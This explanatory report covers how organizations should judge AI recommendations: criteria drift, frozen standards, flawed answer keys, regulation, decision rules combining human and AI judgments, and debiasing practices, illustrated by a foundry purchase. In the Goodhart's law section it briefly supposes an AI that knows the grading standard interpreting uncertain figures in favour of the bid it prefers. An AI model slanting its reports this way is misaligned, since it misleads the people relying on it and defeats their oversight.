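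### How criteria change when people see outputs

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named the problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They asked nine professionals who had built software on language models to design tests for an AI's work. The AI had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to set criteria, mark outputs good or bad, and see how well automated tests matched their marks.

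Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the AI broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Others applied a criterion they had written down and discovered that it was ambiguous. All the participants had a rule against hashtags, but if a tweet said "#Nike", one wanted the AI to leave out Nike entirely, while another wanted it to include "Nike" without the symbol.

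Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the AI's outputs. The study supports the first conclusion better than the second, since the researchers observed participants for only one session. They also did not test whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones.

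*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written before and after seeing outputs. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for AI answers to three tasks. They spent about ten minutes on each task writing criteria before seeing any answers, then about fifteen minutes reading three answers and revising or adding criteria.

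The dietitians could write much of their standard from the task alone, including minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar. Reading the answers also helped one dietitian, who ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an AI recommended them. Other additions are harder to interpret. The dietitians wrote no criteria for how understandable an answer should be until they had seen some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2. Experts also began to ask for bulleted lists and encouragement after reading answers that contained them.

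Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, the machine learning term for fitting a rule so closely to some examples that it fails on others. Their study can't settle this because no group revised its criteria without seeing outputs, so some additions may have come from having more time to think. They recommend that experts write criteria from the task alone and return later to look for errors and omissions in the outputs, but they have not tested this procedure.

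The objection therefore applies to only part of a standard. The pump company knows that it cares about price and late deliveries before it sees any bids, though it may not think of packing until it sees one.

### What newer tools and guidance do about drift

One response is to make criteria easier to change. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, software that scores text records such as résumés or descriptions of patients. A language model compares pairs of records and gives reasons for its preferences, and Attune turns these reasons into criteria. If a user thinks a score is wrong, she can drag that record to another score. Attune then re-scores the records and rewrites its rules to fit the correction.

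This is useful for someone who recognizes a good record but can't explain what makes it good. But it could also automate constructed criteria. If a director dragged Alder to the top, she would get rules that put Alder there, though Attune saves a snapshot after each change, so a colleague could see what she had done.

Attune also lets users build a set of correct scores and measure the software's progress against it. In a study with eight specialists, most added records to this set when they disagreed with Attune's score. If Attune's scores then match the set more closely, they have moved toward the user's opinion, which may be wrong. Chopra and colleagues warn that displaying scores and criteria can create a false sense of objectivity.

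The researchers also compared Attune's scores with experts' scores. Using only the criteria it had derived from the records, Attune matched the expert score for 60% of 86 simulated emergency patients. When the researchers gave it written guidelines that came with the data, it matched 86%. With guidelines, agreement also rose from 18% to 58% for 500 student essays and from 56% to 62% for 500 product search results. Rules from outside the records therefore helped, although the experts had presumably used much the same guidelines to set their own scores.

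Another response is to document changes to the criteria. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for people who use a language model to judge outputs. The questions cover what the criteria are, how they were validated and what they miss. Users try the judge on a small sample that includes difficult cases before they score everything. They then report whether they changed the criteria after the trial and how they decided when to stop.

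Answers to the last two questions would reveal whether a director had kept adjusting her standard until Alder won. However, none of the 45 questions asks directly whether the trial cases stayed out of the final evaluation, and Chehbouni and colleagues do not test whether answering the questions improves judgments.

### Learning or rationalization?

Suppose that after the AI recommends Birch, the director adds a rule that a foundry must be within an hour's drive. She explains that engineers have to visit when castings fail and that Birch's address reminded her of this. The wording of the rule doesn't show whether she has learned something about what the company needs or found a respectable reason to keep Alder, which is forty minutes away.

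Earlier cases provide some evidence. If the company buys parts from four suppliers more than an hour away, and she has never objected to the distance, she should explain why it matters now. The company can check whether faults at distant suppliers took longer to fix. She can also show the rule to a colleague who doesn't know which foundry would benefit from it, and ask whether it belongs in the standard.

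The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns could instead check themselves by looking at outputs from a better AI that never broke the original rule. If they then went back to requiring proper nouns every time, their criterion depended on what the AI could do rather than on what they needed.

These checks test the rule rather than the director's motives. She may want to keep Alder and still be right about distance. If the rule also holds for suppliers she dislikes and predicts problems in cases she had not seen when she wrote it, the company should adopt it, whatever her motives.

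### Develop the criteria, freeze them, then judge fresh cases

People can learn from examples other than the output they are about to judge. The pump company could first write criteria from the task alone, then have the AI make recommendations for eight old contracts. While reading those recommendations, the director could add, drop or reword criteria as often as she liked. The company would then freeze the standard and run the AI on the new bids from Alder and Birch.

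The second set has to be fresh because a person who tries enough rules will find one that fits the first set. Suppose the director prefers a particular verdict on each of five old contracts and considers rules unrelated to a foundry's quality. If each rule has an even chance of giving her preferred verdict on any one contract, it has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of doing so on all five. If she considers 20 such rules, the chance that at least one fits all five is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%. That rule would still have only about a 3% chance of fitting five fresh contracts.

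*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which tests AI systems on physics research tasks, follows a similar order. Experts reviewed the grading criteria, including which alternative kinds of evidence to accept. The researchers admitted a task only after they reproduced the reference result, and they finalized each grading rubric before evaluating the models.

The company can still revise a frozen standard when it learns something new. If Birch's bid shows that it ships castings loose, the director can propose a criterion on packing. The company records the old and new wording, the reason, the case that prompted the change and who approved it. It gives the standard a new version number and re-scores earlier cases under that version. For the current contract, it reports the verdicts under both versions, so that if Birch passes under version 1 and fails under version 2, the board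 can see that the decision depends on packing.

Re-scoring also keeps people from sticking to a rule they no longer believe in. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice marked an output bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. Teachers face the same problem when they find an unexpected mistake while grading exams, and they may revise the marking scheme and regrade the exams already marked.

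A case that has prompted a change to the standard cannot test the new version, because the company wrote that version with the case in mind. A company that buys housings once a year will soon run out of fresh cases, and may have to use invented bids or wait for the next contract. A new AI model may also make new kinds of mistakes, which would mean revising the standard again. For a small purchase, this work may cost more than a bad decision would.

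### A full standard for the supplier case

The table shows what the pump company could write down before running the AI on the new bids. It keeps the criteria, weights and pass mark from the earlier example.

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we buy next year's cast-iron housings from the foundry the AI recommends? |
| Price, 50% | 100 points at our target price, minus 2 points for each 1% above it, from signed quotes |
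| On-time delivery, 30% | Percentage of last year's orders that arrived by the date in the original order, from three customers' shipping logs |
| Casting quality, 20% | Average inspection mark out of 100 for fifty sample castings |
| Pass mark | A weighted total of at least 75. If both foundries pass, the higher total wins. If neither does, we seek a third bid. |
| Reference case A | Cheap but often late: 95 for price, 40 for delivery, 70 for quality. Total 73.5, fails. |
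| Reference case B | Expensive but reliable: 55 for price, 98 for delivery, 95 for quality. Total 75.9, passes. |
| What counts against the recommendation | A total below 75, a higher total for the other foundry, a quote that the foundry won't sign, or no proof that it can make enough housings |
| Who decides | The production manager scores both bids from the source documents. The purchasing director applies the standard and signs. |
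| Exceptions | The director gives a written reason before signing. The finance director approves or refuses it, and the same reason must apply to both foundries. |
| Changes | A new version number, a recorded reason, and new scores for earlier cases |

The reference cases show what the weights mean in practice. A director who would never buy from the foundry in case A may be surprised that it misses the pass mark by only 1.5 points. If so, she should argue for a higher weight on delivery now, while the argument is about an imaginary foundry. Reference cases can also expose ambiguous wording, as the Nike example did.

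In the row on what counts against the recommendation, the director commits to accepting certain facts as reasons to refuse it, even if the AI recommends Alder. Without that row, she could reject Birch's bid for lacking proof of capacity but dismiss the same gap in Alder's as a formality.

The exceptions rule allows for knowledge that the standard leaves out. If the director knows that Birch's furnace is failing, she can say so and the finance director can check. At the end of the year, the company can count the exceptions and see which suppliers they favored. If the same good reason keeps coming up, the company should add it to the next version of the standard.

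### When the measure is not the goal

People judged by a fixed standard may raise their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in 1975. For example, a foundry that knows it will lose points for late deliveries can insist on later due dates in its orders. Its delivery score would rise, but the pump company would wait just as long for its housings. The pump company could counter this by also setting a maximum delivery time.

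An AI that knows the standard might also interpret every uncertain figure in favor of the bid it prefers. This is one reason the production manager scores the bids from source documents instead of the AI's summary. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* hides the grading criteria from the AI systems it tests. The pump company can't hide its criteria, because the AI needs to know how much price matters to recommend the right foundry, but the company can keep the reference cases from the AI.

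A measure can also be accurate and still miss what matters. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers point out that calculations like these come late in research, after someone has built a theory and found a good question to ask of it. As of October 2026, they knew of no notable breakthrough in the field by an AI working on its own. The score is good evidence that the AI can do the calculations, but it doesn't show whether the AI can choose which ones are worth doing. The supplier standard has similar gaps. For example, it doesn't measure whether a foundry will admit to a fault before the pumps leave the factory.

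### When the answer key is wrong

A standard that includes an answer key can contain wrong answers. Chandra and colleagues first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more of their problems. When they looked closer and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the AI's answer was right in each case.

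The researchers also widened the answer key after the final runs, because two problems had not fully specified which conventions to use. This changed the standard after they had seen the outputs, but they disclosed the change and named the two problems. Even with the wider key, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 failed one of the two because it reached a wrong conclusion about how fast a series converges.

Wrong answer keys may be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by physicists of six widely used tests of AI. On four of the tests, the physicists examined 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They attributed only 12 of these failures to the AI. In 143 cases the question or the official answer was flawed, and in 95 the grading software had rejected a correct answer. One of those correct answers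 was P/(3√6), which the software rejected because the key gave the same quantity as √6P/18.

To save the experts' time, the researchers did not recheck questions on these four tests that the AI had apparently got right at least once. This scrutiny was asymmetric because only answers that disagreed with the key prompted a second look, and flawed questions may well remain among those skipped. On the other two tests, the physicists examined every question in their sample, whatever the AI had answered, and found faults in 51 of 106.

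The pump company would have the same problem if it tested its AI on 100 old contracts and graded it against the director's past verdicts on which of two suppliers was better. Suppose 10 of her verdicts are wrong, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Director's verdict right | Director's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 8 |
| AI wrong | 18 | 2 |

The AI matches the key in 74 cases, so it scores 74%. If the company rechecks the 26 disagreements and finds the director's 8 mistakes, the score rises to 82%, which is closer to the true 80%. But this recheck can only raise the score, because it does not cover the two cases in which the AI and the director made the same mistake.

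The distortion is much worse if the AI was trained on the director's old files and repeats all 10 of her mistakes. If it is right in 72 of the other 90 cases, its true accuracy is 72%, but it matches the key 82% of the time. Rechecking the 18 disagreements uncovers none of her mistakes, so the score stays at 82%.

This error is less likely in physics tests than in a choice between two foundries, because a wrong formula or long number rarely matches a wrong answer key by chance.

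The remedy is to also recheck a random sample of the agreements, using the same procedure as for the disagreements. In the first example, rechecking half of the 74 agreements would uncover one shared mistake on average, and doubling the number found gives an estimate of the total. Preferably, the reviewers should not know whether the AI agreed with the key.

### What official rules require

Some regulators already work with acceptance criteria set in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to authorize a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review for a significant change to a device, but they can make the changes described in an authorized plan without one.

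Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing part includes acceptance criteria. For software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating, a plan might allow retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects at least as many real emergencies. If a retrained version fails the criteria, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan. A manufacturer that wants different criteria generally has to go back to the FDA.

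The plans are optional, and they govern changes to the device, not how a doctor judges a particular recommendation. The useful part for the pump company is that someone else approves the criteria before the results exist, and the people who want the change can't rewrite those criteria alone.

Under Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that develop high-risk AI systems must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose, though the Act does not set the thresholds itself. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

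Organizations that use a high-risk system have different duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that these people can stay aware of automation bias, but it does not mention confirmation bias. Neither article requires reviewers to write down criteria, weights or a pass mark before they read a recommendation. Choosing a foundry is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not normally apply to the pump company's AI.

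The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so a company needs to check which date applies to it.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2023, is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. It advises organizations to document how much risk they will tolerate, choose measures for the most important risks, and record their test sets and metrics, then determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether to proceed with it. Each organization sets its own acceptable level of risk. An organization could follow this advice when adopting an AI system and still let each reviewer read a recommendation before deciding what would make it good.

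## Which other practices help, and how much?

Even a good written standard leaves some criteria to opinion, and many purchases are too small to justify writing one. The pump company can also change how its purchasing director works with the AI. It can ask for her own answer first, combine her answer with the AI's by a fixed rule, or have the AI present evidence without recommending anything. It can also use general remedies for biased judgment, such as training or a colleague who argues the other side. In the studies below, the benefits range from nothing measurable to a gain of several percentage points in accuracy.

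### Answering before seeing the advice

The easiest practice is for the director to write down which foundry she would choose before she reads the AI's recommendation. This guards against automation bias, because she has to look at the bids herself and can't later mistake the AI's answer for her own. It also gives the company a record of her initial judgment.

But once she has written "Alder", she has a position to defend. In the self-diagnosis experiment, more than half of the laypeople kept their own diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. In the US trial, physicians who answered first did somewhat worse on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who started with the AI, although the AI had also seen the first group's answers.

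The practice can therefore reduce automation bias but increase confirmation bias. Sticking to her own answer hurts the company if the AI is the better judge and protects it if she is.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten datasets from earlier experiments to measure how people respond when an AI contradicts them. In these experiments, 1,229 people made more than 41,000 decisions between two possible answers, judging material including skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, possible deepfakes and news headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's answer and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they switched 20% of the time. People were better at rejecting wrong advice than at accepting right advice, and the AI's advice was usually right.

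Berger and colleagues did not compare people who stated an answer first with people who did not, so these figures do not show that stating an answer made people stubborn. For four of the datasets, the researchers also had to infer how often people switched, by comparing a group that saw the advice with one that did not.

### Combining separate judgments by rule

The director doesn't have to decide whether to trust the AI at all. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

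1. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without seeing the person's answer.
3. If the answers match, the organization adopts that answer.
4. If they differ, a second person judges the case without the AI's advice, and that person's answer is final.

With two options, this is a majority vote among three judges in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. At the pump company, the production manager could decide when the director and the AI disagreed. The director could still favor Alder in her own judgment, but she could no longer reject the AI's advice for contradicting her.

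Let a again be the share of questions the AI gets right, and h the share each person gets right. If all three judges make independent errors, the tree is right with probability

ah + h²(1 − a) + ah(1 − h).

The first term covers cases where the director and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the director is right and the production manager sides with her, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the production manager sides with it. The table applies the formula to an AI that is right 80% of the time and two people who are each right 70% of the time. In the second row, the director switches as often as people did in the datasets.

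| Who decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Director alone | 70 |
| Director, after seeing the AI's advice | 75 |
| AI alone | 80 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 83 |

In all ten real datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain comes from the cases where the first person and the AI disagree, about a third of the total. The next table uses the average rates to show what happens in these cases.

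| Disagreements in every 100 cases | Right after seeing the advice | Right with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong: 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong, person right: 13 | 10 | 6 |

When the AI is wrong, the tiebreaker does worse than an ordinary advice-taker, rejecting the AI's answer only 47% of the time. This is likely because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. The tree was about 10 points more accurate than advice-taking when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A company that could go bankrupt by following one bad recommendation might still prefer a director who resists the AI's advice.

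Explaining the AI's advice usually did not make it work as well as the tree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 kinds of explained advice, and the tree was clearly better in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time on that task, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, a tree with those accuracies would be right about 70% of the time, so the organization would do much better to follow the AI.

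The tree needs a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the first person must judge every case without help, which gives up much of the time that AI might save. A company can reduce this burden by having a less experienced person judge first and saving its best judge for ties. People in the least accurate third gained about 17 points, compared with receiving AI advice, when one of the most accurate people broke the ties, but lost about one point when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were.

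Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by pairing people who had already answered without AI, rather than running it live. A real tiebreaker would know that the first two judges had disagreed, and might take more care or try to guess what the boss had said. The pump company would also have to keep the director's answer from the production manager, and choose someone who doesn't share her attachment to Alder. When the director and the AI agree, the tree adopts their answer without further checks, so it can't catch a mistake they share.

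### Advice without a recommendation

An AI could also lay out the evidence for and against each foundry and leave the choice to the director, which researchers call hypothesis-driven support. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this with ordinary recommendations in an online experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading. They did ten sets with feedback, then ten without. The AI's help came from GPT-4 outputs, prepared in advance to be right 70% of the time.

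Benk and Miller measured each person's threshold, which is how much evidence they needed before saying a theme was present. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates this threshold from the ability to tell real themes from false ones. The table shows how each kind of help changed the threshold compared with having no AI. Negative numbers mean people needed less evidence.

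| Help from the AI | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

For example, suppose someone accepts 69% of the real themes and 31% of the false ones. If her threshold fell by 0.19 and her ability stayed the same, she would accept about 75% of the real themes and 38% of the false ones. With equal numbers of real and false themes, she would still be right 69% of the time. The experiment likewise found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. A company that tracked only accuracy would therefore miss the change, even if approving a bad supplier costs it far more than passing over a good one.

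A lower threshold isn't always a fault. Without AI, participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved them toward an even balance between the two kinds of error. The difference between the designs is also less certain than it looks, because the effects of a plain recommendation and of evidence alone are only 0.10 apart, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06.

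People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. The extra time would matter to someone who screens hundreds of applicants, but hardly matters to someone who judges two bids a year.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold. The "experts" were members of the public with more relevant knowledge, not professionals. The lack of a link between knowledge and threshold also does not directly show that recommendations affected both groups equally.

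The experiment did not record what participants thought before they saw the AI's help, so it is evidence about the influence of recommendations, not about confirmation bias. A director who already favors Alder could use an AI that offers only evidence to collect more arguments for Alder. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results that give some reason to worry about this. Confirmation bias in people's overall beliefs persisted when they worked with an AI, even though the AI was better than groups of people at identifying credible information. Guidance on how to prompt the AI made no significant difference, but it could still have a modest benefit that the preliminary results did not detect.

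Labeling advice as coming from an AI may make people more careful. Rubin and Benbasat (2025), in *Evidence for enhanced bias-control when using AI recommendations*, argue that people know AI can be systematically biased, which makes them more alert to its biases and their own. Initial results from their online experiment support this. The experiment compared AI advice with advice from a human expert, so even if the result holds, it doesn't show that people judge AI advice fairly.

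### General remedies for biased judgment

Psychologists had studied ways to reduce confirmation bias long before managers consulted AI. The table lists six of them with their main costs.

| Practice | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | The reviewer asks how she would rate the same analysis if it favored the other option | A few minutes per decision |
| Dissent | Someone brings up evidence that the group would not have looked for | Several people's time |
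| Training | Practice and feedback teach people to look for evidence against their view | An hour or two per person |
| Accountability | The reviewer expects to explain her reasoning or answer for the result | Someone has to assess the reasoning or the result |
| Hiding context | Facts that the reviewer never sees can't sway her | Someone else has to prepare the file |
| Competing hypotheses | A grid draws attention to evidence against each option | Half a day of training, and time to fill in each grid |

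The experiments on these remedies described below did not involve AI advice, apart from one in which pilots used automated aids.

**Considering the opposite.** *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, with 150 participants in total, in which people had to consider possibilities that conflicted with their current view. One experiment concerned new evidence on a social issue, and the other how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This makes sense if biased people already believe they are being fair and need a more specific question to answer. For example, the director could ask herself whether she would have accepted the same cost analysis if it had favored Alder.

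This remedy suits asymmetric scrutiny particularly well, because the reviewer compares how hard she checks conclusions she likes with how hard she checks those she dislikes. It takes almost no effort, so even a small effect could make it worthwhile. But she also has to ask the question when she likes the answer, which is when she is least likely to think of it.

**Dissent.** Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favored option, whatever that person really thinks. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

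Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, also found that having a member who really disagreed did more than using a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. They studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

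A devil's advocate may still be better than no dissent. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who weren't. For the pump company, this suggests looking first for a colleague who already prefers Birch, and appointing a devil's advocate only if there isn't one. If everyone writes down a choice before the meeting, the company will know whether it has a real dissenter. An AI that the director tells to argue for Birch is closer to an appointed advocate than to a real dissenter, and she may find it just as easy to dismiss.

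The best evidence for training in these studies is *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). Graduate business students in Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes on a detective game that gave them feedback on their own biases, explanations from experts and practice problems. In a separate class, they received a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. Each student played the leader of a racing team and had to decide whether to race despite the risk of engine failure. The payoffs favored racing, but comparing two graphs showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in cold weather.

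Among the 290 students analyzed in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of those who had not yet played the training game made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. The company would therefore have to train seven or eight people for one more to get such a case right. These percentages match the 19% reduction in wrong choices given in the journal's current abstract, although some copies of the paper give 29%.

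The effect showed little sign of fading. Of the students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had trained within the previous 11 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, students picked their own training sessions, so those who trained before the case may have differed from those who trained after it. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked only at students who trained within three days of the case, and the gap was larger: 48.0% of those who trained before it chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who trained after it. This makes it less likely that differences between the students explain the effect.

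The case also had only one right answer, to withdraw, so students would have done better if the game had simply made them more cautious, even if they tested their beliefs no more fairly. An analysis of their written reasons suggests they did rely less on confirming evidence, but most trained students still made the wrong choice.

**Accountability.** Having to justify a decision may make a reviewer think harder, or it may just make her look for better arguments for what she already believes. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when being answerable to others reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If the director knows that her boss likes Alder, she can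 simply agree with him, and if she has already rejected Birch, she is more likely to defend that decision than to reconsider it.

Lerner and Tetlock also favored asking people to account for how they decided rather than for how things turned out. But a later paper, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), reports three experiments in which accountability for process improved judgment in simple tasks but not in more complex ones.

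In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), 1,850 people spent ten months forecasting political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers randomly assigned each person to be held accountable through scores for accuracy, for the quality of their process, or for both. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of a person's written reasoning, and the rest from behavior that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts.

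The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast. The Brier score measures how far forecasts were from what happened. It ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). The last column gives the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every two-option question to get the same score.

| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
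| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

Holding forecasters accountable for accuracy worked best, though holding them accountable for process led them to write explanations that were more useful to other forecasters. The forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month, whereas the pump company's director would wait a year to learn how one foundry performed, and a flood could spoil the result of a good decision. Judging her by results makes more sense if she buys many small parts with short delivery times. For an annual contract, the company has little choice but to judge her mainly by her reasoning.

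In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes failed. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. Requiring the director to sign an explanation may not make her feel responsible for it.

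**Hiding context.** The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had matched years earlier. This time, the examiners heard a story suggesting that the prints came from different people, and some changed their conclusions. Forensic laboratories can prevent this by withholding facts that have no bearing on the prints, such as a suspect's confession. They can also have examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's.

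The pump company could remove the foundries' names from the bids before anyone scores them, and hide the AI's recommendation from the person doing the scoring. The director might still recognize Alder from its prices. Hiding names also keeps her from using relevant knowledge, such as that a foundry's furnace is failing. It would be better to hide the names during scoring, reveal them before the final decision, and require a written reason for any change.

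Intelligence agencies teach a method called the **analysis of competing hypotheses**. The analyst lists every possible explanation in a grid, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and chooses the one with the least evidence against it. Evidence in favor doesn't count, which is supposed to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they prefer.

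In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organization had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics. The researchers randomly chose half the analysts to learn analysis of competing hypotheses in a half-day session and then use it.

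| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how informative each piece of evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Took account of how common each tribe was | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The trained analysts were hardly more accurate than the untrained ones, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule to count just the evidence against each tribe. Most weighed evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider a better strategy because it discards less information. The results on confirmation bias were mixed, partly because few of the untrained analysts showed much of it. Only four of the 20 untrained analysts whose method the researchers could identify counted just the evidence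 in favor.

The method also doesn't specify how to decide whether evidence is consistent with an explanation, and only one trained analyst applied the scoring rule consistently. Because analysts fill in a grid but decide the scores themselves, the method lacks much of what a written standard would supply. The task was tidier than real intelligence work, but Dhami and colleagues see no reason to expect the method to work better on messier problems.

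### What to record

The pump company needs a log to find out which bias its reviewers have, or whether any of these practices helped. Five entries per decision are enough to start.

| Entry | When to write it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior judgment | Before running the AI | Alder, 70% sure |
| Recommendation | When the AI answers | Birch, with the request and the AI's version |
| Verdict | Before signing | Rejected |
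| Reason | With the verdict | Birch has not proved it can make enough housings |
| Outcome | After a date set in advance | Alder delivered 88% of orders on time |

The software should record the time of each entry, because a prior judgment written after the recommendation can't serve as a baseline. A director who expects someone to use the log against her may write "no preference" every time. Asking for a percentage makes this harder, and promising not to judge her on single entries gives her less reason to do it.

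After enough decisions, the company can compare how often the reviewer accepts recommendations that match her prior judgment with how often she accepts those that don't. Someone who simply distrusts AI, like the skeptical workers in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, might find fault with both kinds. If the reviewer cites a lack of proof only when the AI contradicts her, the company should also check whether the recommendations she accepted had any more proof.

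### Which decisions to audit

The outcome column covers only the foundry that won each contract, so the company also needs people to recheck some decisions. The mistakes that confirmation bias causes are often among the accepted recommendations, which companies may be tempted to skip when rechecking because no one has found fault with them.

In the earlier example, the director checked 200 welcome recommendations once each and 200 unwelcome ones up to four times each. The table shows how many of her verdicts were wrong, and how many of those an error-free recheck of 20 verdicts from each group would find on average.

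| | Decisions | Wrong verdicts | Found in a sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome, accepted | 140 | 50 | 7 |
| Welcome, rejected | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| Unwelcome, accepted | 72 | 6 | 2 |
| Unwelcome, rejected | 128 | 34 | 5 |

Auditing only her rejections could find at most 44 of the 100 wrong verdicts, and would miss the 50 bad recommendations she accepted because she liked them. Auditing only her acceptances would miss the 34 good recommendations she rejected because she did not like them.

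Seven mistakes in a sample of 20 suggest about 49 among the 140 welcome recommendations she accepted. Such estimates are rough, because a sample of 20 from that group could easily contain as few as three mistakes or as many as 11. Auditing 80 of 400 decisions is also a lot of work, so a company can start with the decisions where a mistake would cost most, as long as it chooses them by a rule, such as contract value, and draws from all four groups.

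The auditors should work from the source documents, without seeing the director's prior judgment, her verdict or the AI's recommendation. If they see that she and the AI both chose Alder, they may check Alder's bid as lightly as she did.
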